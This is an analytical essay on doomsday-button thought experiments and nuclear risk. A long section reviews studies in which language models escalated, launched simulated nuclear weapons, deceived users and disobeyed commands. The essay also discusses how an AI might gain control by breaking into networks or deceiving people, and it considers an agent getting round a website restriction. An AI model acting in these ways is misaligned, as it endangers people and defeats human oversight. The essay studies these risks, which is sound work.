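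Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees that guards, unlike spare parts, affect one another's performance. He adds that the issue arises in almost any system where someone has to decide how many people to assign to a critical task. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a simple security system. Shared failures could make additional guards counterproductive. Shirking wasted effort and made the shared failures worse, but overcompensation did not make the system backfire. Although a simulation can show that an argument is coherent, it can't establish how many real guard forces are too large.

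Researchers who study *high-reliability organizations* are more optimistic about redundancy. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity networks, which had far fewer serious accidents than expected for such dangerous operations. They found that overlapping duties could work very well when people trained constantly, reported mistakes without fear of punishment and deferred to whoever knew most about a problem, whatever their rank. On a carrier's flight deck, even the most junior sailor could stop a landing. In such an organization, people are less likely to become careless because someone else is checking their work.

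These findings answer Sagan's point about shirking better than his point about insiders, since a thief can be attentive and well trained. They also come from organizations that get a lot of practice. A carrier crew may handle dozens of landings in a day and learn from each near miss, whereas guards at a nuclear site may never see a real attack, and no launch crew has ever fired a nuclear missile at an enemy. Letting a junior sailor refuse a landing also does little harm, because the pilot can usually go round and try again. Nuclear planners have been unwilling to give junior officers the same power because they fear that a wrongly refused order would leave no second chance.

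## AI systems as the unreliable agent

Most safeguards on nuclear weapons are designed with unreliable people in mind. Writers on risk also imagine an AI with the launch codes, a scenario that combines two separate claims. The first is that giving such a control to any fallible program, however simple, would be dangerous. The second is that a capable AI might gain a control that nobody gave it. These claims need different evidence, and a remedy that fully addresses one risk may do nothing about the other.

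### Given and gained control

One reader has remarked of such scenarios that even an Atari with launch codes would be dangerous. The Atari, a games console from the 1970s, can't plan or want anything. But if somebody wired it to a missile force so that a certain output meant "fire", a programming mistake or a faulty joystick could kill millions of people. The agent premise requires only a real chance of wrong use, which even a very simple program can have. The control and no-rescue premises depend on the weapons and the wiring, so the argument doesn't depend on how clever the program is. Kahn's Doomsday Machine, for example, needed to do little more than count explosions.

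Keeping the Atari disconnected from the missiles is also an easy remedy. Unconnected Ataris are harmless no matter how many there are or how long they run. Anyone who objects has to show that connecting the program brings some benefit, and connecting an Atari brings none.

Gained control requires more, because the system must be able to find a route to the control, such as breaking into a network, deceiving somebody who has access, or designing a weapon of its own. Its training or instructions must also lead it to take that route, and the people guarding the control must fail to stop it. The no-rescue premise must therefore cover what happens before the press as well as after. Showing that the system makes mistakes isn't enough, because stray errors seldom add up to a successful break-in. But the claim is also harder to answer, because such a system would get round the precaution of withholding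 the codes.

A more capable AI system may make fewer mistakes with a control it has but be better at getting one it lacks. Improvements in AI systems can therefore weaken the argument about mistakes while strengthening the argument about gaining access. Bostrom's comparison of humans to children playing with a bomb doesn't directly support either argument, because the bomb represents AI.

### Language models in simulated crises

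In most experiments on this subject, researchers give a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, control of an imaginary arsenal and record what it does. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), models ran invented nations over 14 turns. They escalated even in scenarios that began without a conflict, and occasionally chose to use nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, but later researchers have kept the experiment's basic design.

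In *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations in which 12 models acted as autonomous agents in situations where being helpful conflicted with being harmless or honest. Some agents took catastrophic actions and some deceived, without anyone deliberately inducing them to. Models with stronger reasoning were often more dangerous, and some disobeyed direct commands. When a rule required the agent to get permission first, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, took the catastrophic action in about 1 per cent of runs or fewer. Such a rule only works if the agent obeys it, whereas a physical interlock would also have stopped the runs in which the agent disobeyed.

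The most detailed experiment is in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only verbal descriptions of them, without numbers to rank them.

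The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing badly. Opponents de-escalated in response to nuclear threats and attacks only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 was the most sensitive to circumstances. Its use of tactical weapons rose from 17 per cent of games without a deadline to every game with one, and its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75 per cent. Payne suggests that training on human ratings had given the model a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute prohibition. However, only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

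Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which the game escalated under a rule representing miscommunication, unauthorised action or technical failure. The rule gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of coming out one to three steps more severe than the player intended. In one of these two games, GPT-5.2 had described its attack as "strictly limited to military targets".

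A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that these accidents could only escalate the conflict. In reality, an order can also get lost or a missile can fail to fire. The two accidental wars are therefore better evidence about an unreliable device than about an unreliable agent, although an agent that starts a nuclear campaign when accidents are possible has already taken a very large risk.

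### Where the escalation comes from

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe a similar game with a different result. They put two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute into a crisis and let the AI players set their own aims. The players found ways to avoid war, and did so again after one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. They started using nuclear weapons only when the analysts told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

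League and Dawson suggest that the goals built into a game, rather than anything in the models, may cause the escalation. They acknowledge that they ran each version only a few times, and that their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of picking from a menu. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to separate these factors.

Another explanation is the text the models learned from. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy, including Schelling's and Kahn's, are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on public documents would learn the threats without the doubts. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain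 why League and Dawson's players were peaceful until one of them received a goal. The causes may also work together, if a goal prompts a model to draw on what it has read about winning.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in three scenarios and four languages, with 30 runs of each combination. The model advised Alpha, a country with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest with Beta, which had none. Launching would destroy Beta and win Alpha the contest at once, with no risk of retaliation. The prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics.

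When Alpha was already winning and didn't need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't launch in either language, while GPT-5.2 launched in 100 per cent of the English runs and 97 per cent of the Japanese ones. Touchent then added an instruction to Claude Sonnet's English prompt telling it which language to reason in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs and lost lives, which may reflect how Japanese writers discuss nuclear weapons.

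Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report the largest of the experiments in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences about the threat. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses.

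In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference is not necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

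### What a simulated launch shows

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, with very different results.

| Experiment | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | A launch wins at once and the opponent can't retaliate | 93–100% of runs |
| Payne, with a deadline | Two nuclear powers compete for territory | Every game |
| Payne, without a deadline | The same two powers | 17% of games |
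| Jensen and colleagues | The model recommends one of five options to a real country | Under 2% of answers |

How often a model uses a weapon depends on the test as well as the model. The rows count different things, since a whole game gives a model many chances to use a weapon and a single question gives it one. But that difference can't explain why Touchent's single questions led to launches nearly every time while those of Jensen and colleagues hardly ever did.

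The rules of the games help explain the high rates. In Payne's game, the side that took the more severe action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Touchent described the contest as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Many people who would never hurt anyone have fired missiles in a computer game, so a model's launch in a board game is weak evidence of what it would do with real missiles.

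The experiments are much better evidence against the claim that a model would *never* choose to launch, since a single launch refutes it, at least under the test conditions. They also show that a model's restraint can depend on a deadline or the language in which it reasons. An officer who installed such a model in a real command system would have little idea which other details mattered. This supports the agent premise for given control, because it gives a specific reason to expect wrong decisions in untested circumstances.

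These experiments provide little evidence about how an AI system might gain control of a weapon, because the experimenters supplied the weapon in every case. They also provide little evidence about how human leaders would behave. Panda and Reddie argue that war games exist to study human judgement, and that games between language models provide data only about language models. League and Dawson reply that those models are worth studying for their own sake, since officials may come to rely on them in a crisis.

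A result of zero launches also doesn't rule out a substantial launch rate. Claude Sonnet made no launches in 30 Japanese runs when Alpha was winning, but a model with a true launch rate of 9.5 per cent would do the same about one time in 20. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, researchers would need about 3 million runs without a launch. Even then, the result would apply only to the situations they had tried. League and Dawson compare repeated runs of one model to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer.

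### From a failure rate to a chance of catastrophe

A failure rate measured in tests may not be suitable for the formula for many people with a button. Suppose a model cheats on its task in 0.8 per cent of test runs.

If each run were independent, the chance that the model would cheat at least once in 500 runs would be

1 − 0.992^500 ≈ 98 per cent.

This calculation correctly gives the chance of *cheating*, provided that the model's real tasks resemble the tests. To get the chance of catastrophe, we also need to know how often a cheat causes one. Suppose the model does 100 million tasks and one cheat in a million is catastrophic. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.8, and the chance of at least one is 55 per cent. If only one cheat in a billion is catastrophic, the chance is about 0.08 per cent. Nobody has measured how often cheats are catastrophic, and the chance of catastrophe depends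 almost entirely on that rate.

An average over scenarios can also hide which ones are dangerous. A cheating rate of 0.8 per cent across 25 equally common scenarios could mean 0.8 per cent in each, or 20 per cent in one and zero in the rest. In the second case, a model used only for tasks like the one bad scenario has about a 1 per cent chance of completing 20 tasks without cheating, compared with 85 per cent if the failures were evenly spread. If its tasks never resemble that scenario, the chance is 100 per cent.

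The formula also assumes that the agents fail independently. Copies of a model have the same training, so they may all make the same mistake in the same situation, like the readers of the misprinted manual. The results from Jensen and colleagues suggest that copies behave neither identically nor independently. All five runs gave the same answer to 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in some runs but not in others.

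When catastrophe requires many agents to fail together, shared failures make survival less likely, whereas with the manual they made it more likely because a single press was enough to destroy the world. If ten copies of a model each fail 1 per cent of the time and catastrophe requires all ten to fail, the chance of catastrophe is one in 10^20 if they fail independently and one in 100 if they always fail together. A company that uses one copy of a model to check another may therefore get far less protection than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

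Real incidents are not artificial, as tests are, but reports of them are no easier to turn into probabilities. Suppose an AI agent working on a real website gets round a restriction instead of stopping. This would be more relevant to whether an AI could gain control it was not given than any number of launches in a game, because the agent would have gone beyond what people had allowed it to do. But estimating how often this happens would also require knowing how often such agents met a restriction and stopped, and a website's restrictions are much easier to get round than the locks on a missile.

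A measured failure rate may soon be out of date, because people who notice a failure can make another one less likely, for example by cutting off the agent's internet access. They can do this only if they notice the failure in time and the early failures are survivable.

### Human control, warnings and advice

No nuclear-armed state is known to let a computer launch nuclear weapons on its own. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use them: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel. But in *Delegating Destruction*, the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2026) write that Russia has made no such pledge. The disagreement may be about how explicit a statement has to be to count.

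US President Biden and Chinese President Xi also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposes extending the agreement to all nuclear-armed states. Futurism reported that a senior Trump administration official told Politico the administration "supports the need to maintain human control over nuclear weapons". In the same report, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command and control.

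"Human control" can mean very little. In the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter, which may still be active in some form. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one and had no working link to the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a relatively junior officer in a bunker. Because a person made the final decision, Dead Hand would satisfy a loosely worded pledge of human control. But the officer would have had little to go on except the system's indication that his country was under attack and its leaders were dead.

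AI can influence a launch without controlling it, by shaping what the person in charge believes. Optimists hope that it will make early warning more accurate by processing more data. According to Chatham House, however, peacetime data may be a poor guide to a crisis, and there is no record of a nuclear war to learn from. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of Rivera's co-authors, told Politico that she had heard senior commanders ask for someone who could bring them the results of war games during a crisis. If language models had played those games, the rules for winning territory might shape the advice a commander receives.

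An accurate adviser can still make matters worse if people trust it too much. Suppose that an officer working alone believes one false alarm in 20. The officer then gets an AI adviser that correctly dismisses nine false alarms out of ten. If the officer believes 60 per cent of the false alarms that the adviser endorses, and 1 per cent of those that it dismisses, the chance of believing a false alarm is

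0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 6.9 per cent.

The adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, but the officer now makes more mistakes than before. If the officer believed only 30 per cent of the endorsed alarms, the error rate would fall to 3.9 per cent, which is lower than it was without the adviser. Petrov was in a similar position in 1983, with a satellite system as his adviser, and he doubted it partly because it was new. Schwartz and Horowitz worry about *automation bias*, the tendency to trust computers too much. This bias might lead the next officer to accept the warning.

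Competition makes it harder for states to keep AI out of nuclear decision-making. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) argues that states may deepen their use of AI, despite their interest in keeping humans involved, because they hope for an advantage or fear falling behind. A state that fears losing its ability to retaliate may also adopt a policy of launching as soon as it detects an attack. Its leaders would then have less time to question a warning and more reason to rely on a machine's assessment.

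### Automation as an accident and as a threat

Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin put their thesis in the title of an October 2026 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. AI Frontiers published a piece with nearly the opposite title, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. The two claims are compatible if "start" means different things in each. A president who orders a strike because of a mistaken computer assessment has started the war, but the war would not have happened without the computer's mistake.

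Slovic and Lin's thesis, like the remark about the Atari, does not assume that a machine will seize anything. The natural remedy is to keep machines away from launch decisions. Connecting the Atari had no benefit, so the comparison premise needed no defence in that case. But Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a real government might see a benefit in automation because it could make nuclear threats more effective.

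The argument starts from the problem that a nuclear power may not believe another's threat to attack it, because carrying out the threat would be close to suicide. A computer doesn't take the consequences into account unless somebody has programmed it to. A leader can therefore make the threat more believable by handing the decision to a machine, much as Schelling's boat-rocker does by giving up some control. Nobody can talk the machine out of launching, which makes it dangerous but also useful to the leader issuing the threat.

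Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automating a nuclear threat changes how members of the British parliament and the British public respond to it. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries, including the United Kingdom, if they intervene. Some respondents read that Russia had automated the threat and others that humans remained in control. Automation made members of the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch. It made members of parliament 9 points more likely to support backing down.

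Schwartz and Horowitz call these effects modest and the results somewhat inconsistent. On average, members of parliament did not find the automated threat more believable, even though more of them wanted to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less certain of their estimates. People answering a survey may also react differently from a government with intelligence reports, allies and several days to think.

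Even for a selfish government, an advantage of this size would justify only a very small risk. Suppose that automation really did make an opponent 9 points more likely to give in, and that a nuclear war would be 99 times as bad for the government as success would be good. The expected gain is 0.09, so automation is worthwhile only if it adds less than

0.09 / 99 ≈ 0.09 per cent

to the chance of war. Testers would need some 3,300 realistic runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the machine's own failure rate was below that level. The calculation also leaves out everyone else whom the war would kill. A government that was losing a war might nevertheless take the gamble, especially if its leaders expected to lose power or their lives anyway.

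Such a government might prefer to bluff, since claiming to have an automated system could bring some of the advantage of building one. Opponents would find the claim hard to check, because no state would willingly share the program's code and expose its weaknesses. A treaty would face the same difficulty. Schwartz and Horowitz favour a legally binding ban on automated launch, though they admit that verifying compliance might be impossible, and they hope that a public commitment would at least make states more reluctant to break it. They also recommend that nuclear states make their forces better able to survive a first strike. That would reduce the temptation to automate for a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack, as the Soviet Union did when it built Dead Hand, but not for one that wants to use automation to take its neighbour's territory.

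## The objection that they prove too little

Critics object that these thought experiments prove too little because their conclusions follow trivially from their stipulations. In a story about a madman with a doomsday button, the author stipulates that the agent is unreliable, that one press is enough to cause catastrophe, and that nobody can step in. Critics can accept that catastrophe then has a real chance of happening, but they argue that the story gives no reason to think any real person, weapon or machine fits those stipulations.

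The story establishes only that something is dangerous *if* the agent, control and no-rescue premises are true of it. Similarly, an engineer who wants to close a bridge because a cracked beam could make it collapse under a heavy lorry has to show that the bridge has a cracked beam. *Putting the 'Experiment' back into the 'Thought Experiment'* (Sartori 2023) applies a distinction from real experiments to thought experiments. A thought experiment has *internal validity* if its result holds within the imagined set-up, and *external validity* if the set-up accurately represents a real system. The button story is internally valid, but nobody has shown that it is externally valid.

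The objection can also be put in terms of probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new technology has all three features. An author could tell the same frightening story whether or not it has them, so hearing the story should leave the estimate at 10 per cent. But if a serious accident is three times as likely when the technology has the features as when it doesn't, news of one should raise the estimate to 25 per cent. A story can still help a listener who had never considered the danger, by showing that there is a risk to estimate.

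*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker making a similar point about AI. Pinker grants that people can imagine a "Doomsday Computer" that has evil aims and unlimited power, never switches off, and can't be tampered with. His advice is "don't build one". These four features cover the agent, control and no-rescue premises of a button story.

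Swoboda and colleagues place Pinker's remark within a wider argument that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous AI, such as refusing to build it, denying it weapons or shutting it down. They doubt that people could still stop it once it was superintelligent. By definition, a superintelligence would greatly surpass people at nearly every mental task, including planning and persuasion, so they expect it to find ways round human control. But this reply is also open to the objection that it proves too little, because we can't learn from a definition how much a real machine could do by cleverness alone, without power or equipment.

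An author can also make a story trivial by adding a condition to answer each objection. If a critic points out that real bombs have locks and guards, the author can reply that the madman has the key and the guards are asleep. After enough of these replies nobody can refute the story, but it covers only cases in which every safeguard has failed. Swoboda and colleagues find the same fault in an argument from the other side, which blames all serious danger from AI on human frailty. If its defenders count every possible disaster as a case of human frailty, their claim becomes true of any technology and uninformative about AI.

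Plato's case avoids the objection because Socrates wanted only to refute a definition. The objection applies when an author argues from "this could happen" to "this is likely" or "we should ban it".

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about the ticking time bomb, a story in which torturing a prisoner is the only way to find a bomb before it explodes. Philosophy Now's *Torture and Ticking Bombs* summarises Henry Shue's complaint that the story adds positive features and removes problematic ones, for instance by assuming that the interrogators always have the right prisoner. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *why talk about ticking time bombs* (2009) replies that saying the real world doesn't work that way misses the question, which is whether torture would be permissible *in that case*. This reply is more useful to a moral philosopher than to someone warning about a button, because the warning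 is a claim about how the world works and it is fair to answer that the world works differently.

### Arguments and intuition pumps

The philosopher John Norton argues in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* that thought experiments in science are ordinary arguments in picturesque form. He holds that thought alone can only transform what people already know about nature, and that argument is the way to do this reliably. On this view, a thought experiment fails for the same reasons as any other argument: a false premise or a faulty inference. Norton discusses only science, but expects the analysis to apply elsewhere.

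Norton tests this view on pairs of thought experiments with opposite results. In one experiment, a helicopter rotor doubles in radius and turns half as fast. It sweeps four times the area at half the speed, so it moves twice as much air half as fast, and the lift stays the same. Repeating this forever gives an infinitely large rotor that produces lift while standing still. In the opposing experiment, a small rotor stands still and produces no lift. Doubling its size makes no difference, so an infinitely large one produces none either. Both are easy to picture, but at least one must contain a mistake. A plausible source of the mistake is the step from every finite size to an infinite one, which both experiments rely on.

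Button stories also come in pairs, such as one in which a madman is alone with a doomsday button and another in which a guard has already disconnected it. The inferences in both stories are valid, but the stories differ in one premise, and only somebody who has inspected the real button can say which version is true. In Norton's terms, the too-little objection is that the argument is valid but nobody has supported its premises.

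The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes a difficulty for Norton's view that thought experiments are arguments. Two people may draw different arguments from one thought experiment. If each argument counts as a separate thought experiment, they are not discussing the same one. If one thought experiment can correspond to many arguments, it is unclear in what sense it is an argument. Button stories raise this problem, since people have used them to argue for bans, better people and better locks. But the objection that thought experiments prove too little needs only Norton's more modest claim, that a thought experiment supports its conclusion no better than the argument one can reconstruct from it.

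Daniel Dennett takes nearly the opposite view in *Intuition Pumps* (1996). "They're not arguments, they're stories," he says of thought experiments, and they work by getting people to say "Aha!" He coined the term *intuition pump* to criticise John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle wanted readers to conclude that a computer following such rules would not understand Chinese either.

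Dennett came to think that some intuition pumps are excellent, and he recommends a test he learned from Douglas Hofstadter. The test, described in *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, which collects Dennett's remarks on the subject, is to treat the story as a tool with many settings and "turn all the knobs" to see whether the intuition survives. For example, Searle wrote of "bits of paper", which encouraged readers to imagine far less software than a conversation in Chinese would take. Dennett and Hofstadter advise mistrusting a conclusion that comes from the story's oversimplifications.

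### Turning the knobs on the child and the bomb

In this example, a child is alone with a one-button bomb and has a 10 per cent chance of pressing the button during a day. The table shows the effect of changing one setting at a time, using invented figures.

| Setting | Chance of disaster per day | What would bring the alarm back |
|---|---|---|
| Child, bomb, one button | 10% | |
| Trained adult instead of a child | 0.001% | Leaving the adult in charge for decades |
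| Slow gas leak instead of a bomb | 0.1% | Nobody at home, or a gas with no smell |
| Two keys instead of one button | 1% | A second child who copies the first |

Replacing the child with a trained adult removes nearly all the alarm, but not permanently. A daily chance of one in 100,000 adds up to 9.5 per cent over 10,000 days (about 27 years), roughly the child's chance on a single day.

The slow leak helps only if someone can smell the gas and close the valve, and the figures assume that the parents do so 99 times out of 100. If nobody can, the child is as dangerous as before. The two keys are held by two children, each with a 10 per cent chance of turning one. If they act independently, the chance that both turn their keys is 1 per cent. If the second child turns a key half the times the first does, the chance is 5 per cent.

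Other changes make no difference to the danger, such as replacing the child with a puppy that chews everything. If the bomb didn't tick, the scene would be less frightening but no safer, so that part of the alarm comes from the storytelling.

A story fails Dennett's test if its effect depends on details that shouldn't matter. Apart from the ticking, the story of the child and the bomb does rather well, because the alarm falls when the danger falls. But most of the alarm goes away if the operator is trained, the device acts slowly or more than one person is needed to operate it, and all three are common among real dangerous devices. Someone who finds the story alarming therefore still has to find out which version matches the device that worries them. Dennett also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality, which counts against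 this one because children are rarely in charge of bombs.

### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Writers on AI adjust one of these settings when they choose what to compare AI with. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of AI, has compared developing it to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when young, but as an adult it could tear its keeper's face off, however well the keeper raised it.

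Critics ask why Cotra chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. They accept that the example shows a carefully raised creature *could* turn on its keeper, but not that this is likely, because they see no reason to prefer the chimpanzee except that it leads to the frightening conclusion. The retriever may be the closer match in one respect, since developers select AI systems for good behaviour during training, much as breeders select dogs, and hardly anyone breeds chimpanzees that way.

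The critics would accept a comparison as evidence if it were one case in a *reference class*, a set of similar cases used to estimate how often something happens. But whoever makes the comparison would have to look for all the relevant cases, including the friendly ones.

Some defenders reply that the retriever is the less representative example, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species. This is weak evidence, since people never seriously tried to domesticate most of the others. Their point that domestication took a long time is stronger. Breeders could make mistakes for thousands of years because a bad dog bit only a few people. If an early mistake with AI were catastrophic, developers would not have that chance to learn. But this argument depends on the control and no-rescue premises and doesn't need the chimpanzee example.

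Other defenders say that nobody can think about a future technology without comparing it to something familiar. One critic described AI systems that grow up within human society, share its concepts and befriend people, and a reader objected that this was a disguised comparison with children. The critic answered that he or she meant it as a picture, not an argument. The exchange shows that comparisons are hard to avoid, but that doesn't make them good evidence. People can also now run experiments on capable AI systems, so they depend less on comparisons with animals.

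The most useful reply is that a comparison should be judged by the point its author is using it to make. A difference between the things compared doesn't refute it unless the difference affects that point. The chimpanzee works well if Cotra is arguing that a good upbringing doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but no animal comparison could show that AI will probably turn on people.

The choice of animal also matters less for some risks than for others. A golden retriever with its paw on a doomsday button is about as alarming as a chimpanzee in the same position, because either could press it without meaning any harm. Temperament matters much more if the animal would first have to break into the room.

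### What defenders can still claim

Defenders of button stories can grant most of these criticisms and still rightly say that the stories show good intentions are not enough. In Torres's world of 10 billion people with a Doomsday App, nobody wants to press the button, and the world is almost certain to end anyway. This refutes the view that well-meaning people can safely have any device, however dangerous. But it doesn't show that good intentions are not enough in a particular laboratory, where there may be few staff and the worst possible accident may be minor.

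They can also say that a story identifies which facts matter. The knob test supports this. A safety inspector who had thought about the child and the bomb would know to ask how long the operator will be in charge, who would notice a problem, and whether the key-holders copy each other. But the list may be incomplete. For instance, the story gives an inspector no reason to ask what people would lose by giving up the device.

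A bolder claim is that the story shifts the burden of proof to whoever says that a safeguard exists. This is sometimes reasonable, because anyone who relies on a safeguard has made a claim and should support it. Swoboda and colleagues report that in 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI causing their extinction and turn the computers off, and that he has since become more concerned. A fair reply to his question is to ask who would notice, how soon, and who could reach the switch.

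But someone who says that *no* safeguard exists is also making a claim, and telling a story in which that claim is true doesn't support it. Sceptics can also assign the burden of proof to suit themselves. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the reasoning of the investor Marc Andreessen, who says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The reconstruction adds his unstated premise that the destruction of humanity by AI is an extraordinary claim. That premise needs an argument as much as the worried side's premises do.

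A conclusion needs more support than seeming obvious. In *Science as Intuition Pump*, Williams and Barwich (2025) quote the philosopher David Chalmers on the qualities of conscious experience. Chalmers says that the obviousness of what he is describing "helps shift the burden of proof further onto the other side". Dennett, as Williams and Barwich read him, treats such intuitions as a starting point and expects people to revise them in light of scientific findings. An intuition about a button deserves the same treatment, especially if adding a second key would remove the intuition.

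A claim that the makers of a device bear the burden of proof can be well supported. They usually know more about the device than anyone else and can test it more cheaply, and similar devices may have a record of failure.

High stakes can also be a reason to put the burden of proof on the makers, but the argument needs figures. If a safeguard costs 1 and a catastrophe would cost 10,000, the safeguard is worth having if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 10,000. It may then be reasonable to require the makers either to fit the safeguard or to show that the risk is below one in 10,000. If the safeguard costs 1,000, it has to lower the chance by more than one in ten, and whoever demands it should have much better evidence of danger. The same story could accompany either safeguard, so we can't use it to decide who has to prove what.

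### Testing the premises on a laboratory technique

Suppose somebody warns that a new laboratory technique would let any trained biologist start a pandemic. The scenario resembles Bostrom's easy nukes thought experiment, in which many people are able to do great harm. But the warning is credible as a claim about the real world only if there is evidence for each of its premises.

The *agent premise* concerns how often trained biologists would misuse the technique, by accident or on purpose. Estimating this requires both records of laboratory accidents, as evidence about mistakes, and records of past attacks, as evidence about malice. Both also have to be compared with the number of people at work, since twenty accidents a year would be alarming among 100 laboratories but reassuring among 100,000.

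The *control premise* depends heavily on the word "any". The technique may work only for a few specialists with years of practice, in which case most trained biologists have nothing equivalent to the button. Nobody should test this by trying the technique, but independent reviewers could examine how often people with ordinary training succeed at harmless work of similar difficulty. The reviewers may have to keep the details secret and ask everyone else to trust their judgement, so some of them should have nothing to gain from the answer.

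The *no-rescue premise* requires evidence about what would happen after a release, including how soon doctors would notice unusual cases, whether existing vaccines and treatments would work, and how many past outbreaks died out before spreading widely. Unannounced drills would show whether health authorities respond as quickly as planned.

The *exposure premise* requires a count of the people who have the training, the equipment and some way to learn the technique. That count will be smaller than the number of biology graduates. The premise also requires a forecast of how the count will change as equipment gets cheaper. Righetti's estimates suggest that the newcomers may be less likely to attempt an attack than the people who already have the skills.

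These figures can greatly change the conclusion. Suppose that 100,000 people have the means to start a pandemic, and that each has a one in a million chance per year of trying. If every attempt succeeded, as the story assumes, the chance of at least one pandemic in a decade would be about 63 per cent. If evidence shows that only one attempt in 20 causes an outbreak, and that health authorities contain nine outbreaks out of ten, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. Evidence that ten times as many people have the means would raise it.

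Whether a 0.5 per cent risk justifies a particular remedy depends on the *comparison premise*. If a pandemic would kill 2.5 million people, the expected toll is about 12,500 deaths per decade, and a licensing scheme that halved the risk would save about 6,000 lives on average. But if the scheme also delayed a vaccine that would have saved 10,000 people, it would do more harm than good. Faster detection of outbreaks might reduce the risk as much without slowing any research, and it would help against natural epidemics too.

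## The objection that they prove too much

Other critics say that if the reasoning in a button story were sound, it would also establish conclusions that hardly anybody accepts. One version is that every person and institution is unreliable to some degree, so nobody could safely hold any dangerous power. Another is that careless people use cars, ladders and kitchen knives, so we would have to ban ordinary technology. A third is that fallible people have had nuclear weapons since 1945, so we should already be dead.

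A defender can answer each version by finding a premise that is true of the button but false of the parallel case.

### Everyone is unreliable

An air traffic controller can kill hundreds of people with one wrong instruction, and no controller is infallible. If any chance of error were reason enough to take away a dangerous power, we would have to dismiss every controller, and aircraft would collide more often. The *comparison premise* is false here, because dismissing the controllers is worse than keeping them. Likewise, the friend who keeps the madman's weapons in Plato's case might go mad himself. Socrates can still say that the friend should keep them for now, because he is safer than their owner.

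Someone has to direct aircraft near a busy airport, so we can only ask who would do it best. There is no such need for anyone to hold a doomsday button, so if people can dismantle it, they can consistently say that no one is reliable enough to have it while letting air traffic controllers keep working.

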